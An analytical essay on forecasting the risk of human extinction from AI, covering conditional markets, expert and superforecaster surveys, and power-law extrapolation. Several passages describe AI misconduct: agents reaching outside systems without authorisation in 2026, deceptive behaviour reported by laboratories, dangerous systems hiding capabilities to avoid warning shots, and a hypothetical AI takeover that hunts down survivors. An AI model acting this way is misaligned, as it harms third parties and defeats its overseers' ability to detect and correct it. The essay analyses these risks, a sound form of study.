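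One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

### Measuring updates from market prices

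Both studies relied on people's predictions of how they would react to events that hadn't happened, and nobody knows how well such predictions match real reactions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used changes in market prices instead. It gave eight language models the same recent news about each of 293 settled Polymarket questions. Each model had to propose a yes-or-no question that would settle within a given 30-day window and whose answer would be informative about the original question.

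A separate AI system searched the news for the answer to each proposed question and the time it became known. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after. They scored the change using D, the divergence formula above.

The value of information depends on what traders would believe after either answer, but we only observe one answer. Averaging D over many questions avoids this problem, provided that price changes average to zero, as changes in coherent beliefs should. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 pairs of prices and found that, at every price level, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of the average price before.

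The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Choosing a time at random scored 0.007 bits, because prices are always moving. For a market at 50%, these scores correspond to price changes of about 7 and 5 percentage points. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Choosing the moment of the largest change in hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits. More capable models tended to do better, so newer ones may beat random timing by more.

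Small differences in wording mattered a great deal. One market was about whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of December. One model's question was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and when they arrested two people, the price change was worth 0.135 bits. Another model's question also required charges. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and the price change was worth only 0.002 bits.

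Some AI precursors have the same weakness. The question about a million deaths resolves only after a panel of experts has judged the world's response, which could take up to two years. Most people would have changed their minds about AI long before the panel reported.

Unrelated news can also move a price during the same 48 hours, and nobody can apply the method directly to extinction because it has no reliable market price. But the results suggest that informative questions are hard to find even when the outcome is only months away and traders are free to react.

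### Are warning shots bad news?

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to reveal a danger without ending in catastrophe. The experts in the conditional trees study said that administrative disempowerment by 2030 would nearly double their estimate of the risk of extinction. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found their confidence surprising. He accepted that a warning shot probably means AI is more dangerous, but thought it far from obvious that this would outweigh the extra caution it might prompt. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding warning shots.

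A simple model with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI systems are dangerous. The chance of a warning shot is 60% if they are dangerous and 20% if they aren't, since harmless systems can cause accidents too. Dangerous systems have a 10% chance of causing extinction if no one responds, and harmless systems have no chance of causing it.

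| Assumption | Extinction after a warning shot | Extinction without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| The response halves the risk | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| The response removes four-fifths of the risk | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The response halves the risk, but half of dangerous systems never give a warning | 1.4% | 1.8% |

In the second row, people respond quite well, but a warning shot still raises the estimate of extinction because it makes it much more likely that the systems are dangerous. The response would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk for the estimate to be lower after a warning shot than without one. The sign reverses for a different reason in the last row, where half of the dangerous systems hide their capabilities and a long quiet period is therefore no longer reassuring.

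The experts could reasonably hold their view if they expected a weak response. Some people interviewed for the study stated that assumption. The person who suggested the question about administrative disempowerment described a warning shot followed by an inadequate response, such as "security theater". The final question left out the response, so it counts the event even if governments react well. By contrast, the question about a million deaths applies only if experts judge that the response reduced the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than 10%. That condition rules out most of the protective effect, which may be one reason the question scored so highly.

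Another interviewee suggested an AI disaster that leads to close cooperation between the United States, China and other countries. That outcome would presumably lower the estimate of extinction. Whether an AI disaster should raise or lower someone's estimate may therefore depend on how she expects governments to respond, which a market on the disaster alone doesn't measure.

### The incidents of 2026

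In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reached the computer systems of outside organisations without authorisation. Several of these incidents began during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The developers contained the agents and paused some of their work on advanced models. These incidents are close to what people meant by warning shots, so they are worth checking against the precursors that researchers had already written down.

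| Precursor | Did the incidents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Developers disable an AI system for seeking power, by 2050 | Arguably |
| A leading laboratory's AI system behaves deceptively, by 2030 | Probably, though perhaps before 2026 |
| AI-caused administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | No |
| AI involvement in nuclear weapons, by 2030 | No |
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | No |

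The power-seeking question comes closest. It requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after the system does one of several things, such as hacking, on its own initiative. The most advanced models cost far more than $5 million. It is unclear whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system, because the underlying model still exists and its developer can start it again. Someone judging the question strictly might wait for a developer to retire a model permanently.

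The deception question is much easier to satisfy. It requires only that a leading laboratory report deceptive behaviour by one of its most advanced systems, and laboratories had published such test results before 2026. Read literally, the question may have resolved yes without anyone treating it as a turning point. The sceptical superforecasters had said that a yes would roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk, but they may have been imagining something more dramatic than these test results.

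Other questions that sound relevant don't fit. One popular question is whether an AI will "escape containment" by 2029, which requires it to end up running on another server without a human deliberately copying it there, so breaking into a server isn't enough. The question about METR's findings requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, which unauthorised hacking alone doesn't establish.

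It is unclear whether extinction forecasts moved. The 2% forecast on Metaculus dates from October 2025 and Manifold's conditional prices from May 2026, both before the first public reports of these incidents in July. Showing a change would require later forecasts, preferably from the same people.

The conditional trees study suggests how large a change to look for. On average, the experts said that a shutdown for power-seeking would multiply their estimates of extinction by 1.4, and the superforecasters said 2.4. Applied to the group averages, those ratios would raise the experts' estimate from 17% to about 24% and the superforecasters' from 0.25% to 0.6%. These figures are for a shutdown at any time before 2050. A shutdown in 2026 might reasonably worry people more, since it would suggest that powerful systems are arriving early.

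A change of that size would be hard to attribute to the incidents. Multiplying the Metaculus forecast by 1.4 would raise it from 2% to 2.8%, and a few new forecasters could have the same effect. Individual forecasters also change their minds for unclear reasons. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the follow-up in 2024, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether events had changed their minds or they had just thought harder about the scenarios.

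## Can the risk of extinction be extrapolated from smaller disasters?

Instead of searching for informative precursors of different kinds, a forecaster can stay with one kind of event, an AI disaster, and vary its size. She starts with the probability of a disaster that kills a million people, say, then asks how often a disaster of that size would go on to kill a tenth of humanity, and how often one of that size would kill everyone. Extinction by AI includes every smaller AI disaster, so if C₁ and C₂ are disasters of rising severity,

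P(E) = P(C₁) × P(C₂|C₁) × P(E|C₂).

Markets can help with the early terms. The last has to come from judgement, or from assuming that a pattern among smaller disasters continues.

### The Ragnarök series

Metaculus has a set of questions, the Ragnarök series, that covers most of this chain. In the first, Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks whether the population will fall that far within any five-year period. The forecast was 35% in August 2025. The next two questions are conditional. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying gives

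0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6%

for an AI catastrophe that kills nearly everyone by 2100.

For the final step to extinction, a separate Metaculus question gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million, about 5% of its current size. Metaculus has also shown 29%, again from 44 forecasters. With these figures, the chain gives a 0.6% or 0.8% chance of extinction from AI. But the 22% and 29% figures cover every cause of the fall, and survivors of an AI catastrophe might have worse prospects than survivors of a nuclear war. The direct forecast on lbiii's question, that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, was 2%. The chain would match that forecast if about three-quarters of AI catastrophes that kill 95% of people left fewer than 5,000 alive.

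The answer has changed a lot in two years:

| Date | Catastrophe by 2100 | Caused by AI | Kills at least 95% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| June 2026 (first figure from August 2025) | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

Most of the fall comes from the question about killing at least 95%. That question had 226 forecasters when the median on Tamay's question was 68%, and 329 when the median was 30%. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post comparing forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, a quarter of individual forecasts in early 2025 were at or below 15% and another quarter were at or above 87.5%. With so few forecasts near the middle, a modest number of newcomers can move the median a long way. The fall may therefore be weak evidence that anyone changed their view of AI.

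Forecasters also have the usual incentive to ignore worlds in which they die. Someone who thinks that half of AI catastrophes would kill 95% of people, and who cares about points only if she survives, should enter about 5% instead of 50%. This incentive may matter less for questions that settle in 2100. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put the chance that a forecaster would be alive, still care and find Metaculus still running at around 1 in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate ought to outweigh such an unlikely reward.

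### Incoherent answers

Metaculus forecasts at one time gave a 1% chance that more than 95% of people would be killed by 2100 and a 2% chance that humanity would go extinct by then. Extinction requires the loss of more than 95% of people, so it can't be more likely. Rounding might have exaggerated the gap but couldn't have reversed the order. The forecasts were probably inconsistent because different people answered the two questions.

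Another comparison is less clear-cut. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, compares a 0.3% forecast of extinction with a 12.16% chance, implied by the Ragnarök series, of losing more than 95% of the population. The post treats these as contradictory, but they are consistent if humanity nearly always recovers from such a loss. Only about 2.5% of near-extinctions would then end in extinction, compared with the 22% that Metaculus forecasters gave when asked directly. Weighting forecasters by their track records cut the 12.16% to 3.66%, which raises the implied figure to 8%.

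This also happens outside Metaculus. The same post describes a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a higher probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by losing control of AI than to the same outcomes caused by AI in any way.

The forecasts do agree on one thing, which is that AI catastrophes are unusually likely to be complete. In September 2023, the track-record-weighted forecasts for 2100 were:

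| Cause | Kills at least 10% | Kills at least 95% | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |

AI was about twice as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe but more than fifty times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The gap has since narrowed. In September 2026, Metaculus gave a 7% chance that a biological catastrophe would kill 95% of people, compared with 30% for AI in June. But a forecaster who applied one hazard's chance of escalation to another could still be wrong by a factor of four or more.

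### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller and more carefully chosen group about both catastrophe and extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives the figures for all causes combined, shown in the last two rows below.

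| Group and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Experts in all fields, any cause | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The experts put the probability of AI extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and the probability of AI catastrophe nearly six times as high. The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether extinction would follow if it did. This is mildly encouraging for using markets, because a market on the catastrophe could at least pay out in some of the worlds where it happens.

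The 18% and 25% are ratios of medians, though, and a ratio of medians need not be anyone's conditional probability. Take three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Ben | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Cat | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |

The median for catastrophe is Ben's 2% and the median for extinction is Cat's 0.5%, so dividing the medians gives 25%. None of the three forecasters has a conditional probability close to that, and the median of their conditional probabilities is 5%. Dividing the averages gives 11%. That figure is coherent, because someone with the group's average beliefs would hold it, but Cat influences it more than the others do because her estimate of catastrophe is high. Only dividing each person's own answers, or asking them directly, shows what forecasters think about escalation.

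The ratio also depends on the deadline. The superforecasters put AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and AI extinction at 0.0001%, a ratio of 1%. For 2100, the ratio was 18%. The increase makes sense if they expected later AI systems to be more capable of turning a catastrophe into extinction. It also makes extrapolation less reliable, because a death-toll market that settles in 2029 covers the disasters least likely to lead to extinction.

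The extinction estimate is probably the less reliable number in each ratio. Karger, who worked on the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. The second form asked for odds and gave different examples. Experts may be less suggestible, but a much smaller error could easily turn a ratio of 18% into one of 2%.

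Newer studies haven't replaced these ratios. The adversarial collaboration asked about existential catastrophe by 2100 but did not also ask about a disaster killing a tenth of humanity. It did ask about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including cases where AI halves the population and leaves the survivors much worse off. The concerned group gave this broader set a 40% probability and the sceptics gave it 30%. These forecasts are far closer together than the two groups' forecasts for 2100, so part of the disagreement about extinction this century seems to be about timing.

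### Extending a power law

A different approach is to look at how quickly disasters of other kinds become rarer as they get larger, and to continue the pattern. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses a power law, in which the chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level s is

P(S > s) = ks^(−α).

The constant k sets how common disasters are overall, and the exponent α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. For deaths in wars, α is about 0.41. Wars with twice the death toll are therefore about 25% rarer, so the expected deaths from wars of each size rise by about half with every doubling. The largest events account for most of the expected deaths whenever α is below 1, while smaller events do when α is above 1.

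For extinction, the useful quantity is the chance that a disaster which has reached severity s₁ goes on to reach s₂. The constant k cancels, leaving

P(S > s₂ | S > s₁) = (s₁/s₂)^α.

The table applies this to a world of 8 billion people, using exponents Hanson collected from earlier studies. It assumes for now that everyone dies once severity reaches 8 billion.

| Source of the exponent | α | From 1 million deaths to extinction | From 800 million deaths to extinction |
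|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | 9.7% | 55% |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 2.5% | 39% |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 0.5% | 26% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.0003% | 4% |

The choice of exponent changes the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about 28,000 when extrapolating from a disaster that kills a million people, and by a factor of 14 when extrapolating from one that kills a tenth of humanity. The tournament's ratios of 18% and 25% correspond to exponents of about 0.75 and 0.6. The usable markets cover the smaller disasters, from which extrapolation is least reliable.

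There is no record of mass-casualty AI disasters from which to estimate α, but we can try to estimate it from forecasts. In early 2025, Metaculus gave an 80% chance that a malfunctioning AI would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. If disasters occur independently, these forecasts imply an average of 1.61 disasters above the first threshold and 0.29 above the second, a 5.6-fold drop. Measured in deaths, the second threshold is ten times the first, so α is about 0.75. Extrapolating to 8 billion deaths gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 500,000.

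Measured in dollars, the second threshold is 200 times the first. Manifold's billion-dollar question counts each death as $10 million of damage, so $200 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths. The exponent then falls to about 0.32, and the estimated chance of extinction before 2032 rises to 0.4%. The same two forecasts therefore lead to estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of about 2,000, depending on which half of the wording forecasters had in mind.

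Even a well-measured exponent leaves open what happens near the top of the scale. Hanson considers two possibilities. In the first, a disaster of severity S kills S people until it reaches the total population T, at which point it kills everyone. (His formula prints "max" where the argument needs "min".) This describes disasters in which the strength of the blow matters and differences between people hardly do. In the second, people vary in how well they can resist, because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are, and the number of deaths D follows

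1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

A disaster with S equal to the whole population now kills only half of it. To leave fewer than 100 survivors out of 8 billion, S would have to be about 80 million times the population.

With an exponent close to that for wars, the first rule gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that destroys humanity. The second gives a yearly chance of less than 1 in 3 million for killing everyone and 1 in 500,000 for leaving fewer than 100 people, which Hanson assumes is too few to recover. Over 75 years, the 1 in 1,000 chance becomes about 7%, and the 1 in 500,000 chance becomes about 0.015%. Both rules fit the same history of smaller wars, and no data exist on events that killed most of humanity. Hanson warns that researchers dispute whether power laws fit such data better than other distributions, such as the lognormal, and he calls his analysis "very crude".

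### Would a takeover skip the smaller disasters?

Many people worry that an AI system could deliberately take control from humans. Such a system would have good reason to avoid causing a medium-sized disaster first, because people might respond by shutting it down. If it waited until it was confident of winning, the death toll could go from zero to the entire population, with no smaller disasters from which to estimate a trend.

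If accidents and misuse had a 10% chance of killing at least ten million people this century, and 1% of such disasters ended in extinction, extrapolating from them would give a 0.1% chance of extinction. If there were also a separate 5% chance of a takeover that killed everyone, the total chance of extinction would be about 5.1%. Market prices would not correct the lower estimate, because traders who care only about payouts in worlds they survive would ignore the takeover and price a contract on at least ten million deaths at about 10 cents.

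A hostile AI might also look for survivors if they could rebuild or create a rival system. In a war or a pandemic, the last survivors tend to be the hardest to kill because they live in remote places or have some immunity, which is the reason for Hanson's second rule. Such differences would offer much less protection against an AI that searched for survivors than they do against a virus.

Some of the tournament's forecasters thought this unlikely because killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, and an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people who live far from anywhere important. On that view, a takeover might kill a large share of humanity but leave the rest alive. Past death tolls can't settle this dispute, because it depends on the AI's goals and how little effort it would need to achieve them.

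Extrapolation is much easier to justify for accidents and misuse, where the chance of a million deaths is evidence about the chance of a billion. An engineered virus could kill thousands or billions depending on how well it spreads, and Hanson notes that large plagues and wars often begin as small ones that go wrong. A commenter on Manifold's market about AI killing more than 5% of humanity suggested that a disaster that stopped at that level would most likely come from someone using a less-than-superintelligent AI to create a pandemic.

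*Probability of AI-caused disaster* also predicts that severity will rise gradually, as people steal, leak or openly release AI systems and malicious or careless users cause larger incidents with more capable systems. But it adds that strict security rules might prevent any notable incident until an AI was capable enough to get around them, in which case the first disaster could be quite large. A period without incidents would then be hard to interpret, as it is when dangerous systems avoid giving warning shots.

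Weaker systems might also attempt a takeover and fail, which would produce some disasters of intermediate size. The expected number of failed attempts depends on whether AI systems can judge their own chances of success, and I don't see how we could learn that from a market on death tolls. Extrapolation seems reasonable for estimating the risk from misuse, if the starting disaster is already very large, but poor for estimating the risk from takeover.

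### What refuge tickets could add

Hanson's refuge tickets avoid some of these problems because the buyer's reward is survival, so nobody has to pay her afterwards. The useful figure is how much more a refuge ticket costs than the matching resort ticket.

For example, say that an ordinary week at the resort costs $500, a resort ticket valid only after a named AI incident costs $50, and the matching refuge ticket costs $60. The resort ticket suggests a 10% chance of the incident, if an incident wouldn't change how much people want a holiday. The extra $10 is what buyers pay for protection. If V is the amount a buyer would give to be among the survivors,

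$10 = 0.10 × P(disaster that week | incident) × V.

If V is $1 million, the chance of a disaster that week, given the incident, is 0.01%, and if V is $10 million, it is 0.001%. To estimate the probability, we would need to know how much buyers want to outlive most of the people they know, which probably varies enormously from buyer to buyer.

The extra $10 also reflects the wrong set of disasters. It includes a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity, since a sealed mine would be safer than a city, and it excludes anything that could reach the mine. A disaster that killed everyone except the refuge's residents would count as extinction under the definitions that draw the line at 5,000 people. It might also lead to literal extinction, because Hanson's reference point for recovery is a hundred people living close together, and the refuge he imagined would hold about eighty.

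Refuges help most when people's chances of survival vary a lot. If those chances vary little, as in Hanson's first rule, a disaster almost never leaves humanity near the borderline where a few dozen extra survivors would matter. Extinction is also far more likely under that rule.

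## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whose extinction estimate to trust?

Near-term questions can also test the forecasters. We can score people on questions that have settled and give more weight to the extinction estimates of those who did best. The questions can be about things that aren't precursors to catastrophe, such as hydrogen prices, as long as a forecaster's record on them reveals good judgement.

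Using near-term accuracy to decide whose extinction estimate to trust rests on a large assumption, that skill at forecasting short-run events carries over to a rare event that may be decades away. People become good at short-run forecasting partly by starting from how often similar things have happened and by finding out quickly when they were wrong. Nobody can do either for human extinction. A superforecaster who is excellent at predicting next year's elections might therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

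### The tournament's near-term scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers the most direct test, because its participants forecast both near-term events and extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

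The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of these results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The overall scores are therefore no reason to prefer the AI experts' estimate of a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

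The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
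| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They overestimated progress on climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

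The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the best forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others. But a test with only 38 questions is noisy and could hide a real relationship.

Before these questions settled, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of risk. Their skill at this could be a sign of good judgement, but it could also be that people with unusually high estimates are worse at guessing what everyone else thinks.

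Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. If we took the weighting method literally, we would give the no-change rule at least as much weight as a typical superforecaster, even though it would put the chance of extinction at zero every year until extinction happened.

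Scores can still identify people whose forecasts deserve little weight. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The scores also support combining forecasts, because the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the median extinction forecast depends heavily on how many experts and how many superforecasters the organisers invite.

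### The expert panel

The Institute has since begun surveying AI experts, superforecasters and the general public every month through a panel called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

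OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, so by that measure GPT-5.2 improved the total by only two.

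The next example is harder to explain by the small size of a test. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a programming task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December had already happened.

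Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected 2030. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. It will therefore be hard to distinguish the two groups by their future accuracy scores.

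Some LEAP scores will also be hard to interpret. The AGI question resolves based on whether more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so it partly tests how well people predict the panel. The Institute has revised *Introducing LEAP* to correct an error about another question that asked forecasters to predict people's judgements.

Other records of AI forecasting are more mixed. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

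Some people overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, made detailed predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. A ranking based on AI progress might therefore put company leaders near the top, but few people would adopt those leaders' extinction estimates because of that ranking.

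### How far can a few dozen questions separate two forecasters?

Suppose an optimist puts extinction at 0.4% and a pessimist puts it at 3%. We start by giving them equal weight, so our estimate is 1.7%. Both have also forecast the same 38 near-term events, with the optimist giving each event a 20% chance and the pessimist giving each a 25% chance. Ten of the events happened.

Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the events are independent, this ratio is

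(0.25/0.20)¹⁰ × (0.75/0.80)²⁸ ≈ 1.53

in the pessimist's favour. Her weight rises from 50% to about 60%, and our estimate of extinction becomes

0.60 × 3% + 0.40 × 0.4% ≈ 2.0%.

The 38 questions have moved our estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points, even though the pessimist's forecasts were almost exactly right. If her 25% is correct, we should expect the odds in her favour to reach 20 to 1 only after about 400 such questions. Questions to which both forecasters gave the same probability would not change the odds.

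Even this small change relies on the calculation's assumption that whoever has the better near-term probabilities also has the right probability of extinction. Someone who thinks near-term accuracy is unrelated to accuracy about extinction would have no reason to move from 1.7%.

The tournament's AI questions seem much more decisive. If we treat each group as one person and multiply the ratios from the four outcomes in the table, the result favors the experts by about 65 to 1. If we had started with equal weights on the two groups, that would raise our estimate almost to 3%. But multiplying is valid only if the outcomes were independent, and all four probably happened because language models improved faster than people expected. If we count them as one surprise and use each group's average, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 and the estimate is 2.3%.

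Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that several people at the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed about how to count these misses. Some saw no special problem, since good forecasters are sometimes wrong. They thought all AI capabilities tend to move together, so the misses between 2022 and 2026 were really one large miss, and the usual methods should work again later. Others suspected that AI is an unusual field, in which starting from past frequencies does worse than trusting a big idea such as the steady gains from building larger models. If they are right, a strong general record could be a bad sign on AI questions, because it may show that a forecaster relies on past frequencies.

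An extinction estimate depends on more than accurate forecasts of AI progress. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed much less about how capable AI would become than about its consequences, and benchmark scores are little help in predicting those. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that AGI or similarly powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their estimates of AI extinction more than quadrupled, but to about 1%, below the experts' 3%.

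### Does skill carry over to harder questions?

AI forecasters provide some evidence that skill on one type of question does not always carry over fully to another. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are only modestly different. Newer systems may do better, and humans may not have the same weakness.

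The researchers also considered telling an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress. They said this doesn't work because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what those views imply. This matters for anyone who hopes to correct a forecaster's known bias and then trust its corrected extinction estimate.

There is very little evidence about long horizons, because few researchers want to wait decades for their results. Astral Codex Ten calls one study of 25-year forecasts a "lone bright spot", but it tested only humans. The tournament's next large group of questions settles in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Those results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, but not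 whether they can tell a 0.4% chance of extinction from a 3% chance.

### Should governments use the numbers at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue against basing policy on estimates of AI extinction risk. They first published the essay in 2024 and reposted it because they think the estimates have since gained influence without becoming more rigorous. They argue that people trust probabilities because most of the ones people encounter come from tested methods. Insurers can count past accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but an estimate of AI extinction risk has no comparable basis and may be only a guess. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence and ignore the number until we got it.

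They also argue that political legitimacy requires a government to explain its restrictions to the people it restricts, especially when the restrictions are costly, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an explanation. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

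The strongest reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that policymakers already routinely consult experts, and Tetlock, the Institute's chief scientist, wants precise predictions to replace overconfident proclamations. An official who rejects a law as too costly has assumed that the risk is low, even if she never writes down a number. If she does, other people can challenge it and compare it with her other beliefs. A reader commenting on the original essay at AI Snake Oil argued that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, so policies should also work if the risk is high.

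The reply is persuasive about the need for some estimate, but it doesn't make the existing estimates any better. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and a government considers its cost as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction. The law is worth passing only if the risk is above 1%. The optimist's estimate of 0.4% is below that threshold and the pessimist's 3% is above it, and the government can't tell from their forecasting records whom to believe. A law with the same benefit and a fifth of the cost would be worth passing on either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that this law would achieve nothing if the risk were negligible, and no question settled so far rules out a negligible risk.

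## What does a price conditional on an AI policy measure?

A government that can't establish how large the risk from AI is might still want to know whether a particular law would reduce it. A pair of conditional markets can estimate the chance of a disaster if the law passes and the chance if it doesn't, but the difference between them isn't necessarily the law's effect. Governments tend to pass such laws when they have reason to worry, so the first chance can be higher even when the law makes everyone safer.

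### The fair price

The refund rule makes P(O|B) the break-even price of a conditional contract, where O is now an AI disaster and B is the policy. To prove this, start with the buyer's profit at a price of r:

| What happens | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|
| Policy and disaster | 1 − r |
| Policy, no disaster | −r |
| No policy | 0 |

A risk-neutral trader cares only about her average profit, which is

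P(B and O)(1 − r) − P(B and not O)r = P(B and O) − rP(B).

This is zero only when

r = P(B and O) / P(B) = P(O|B).

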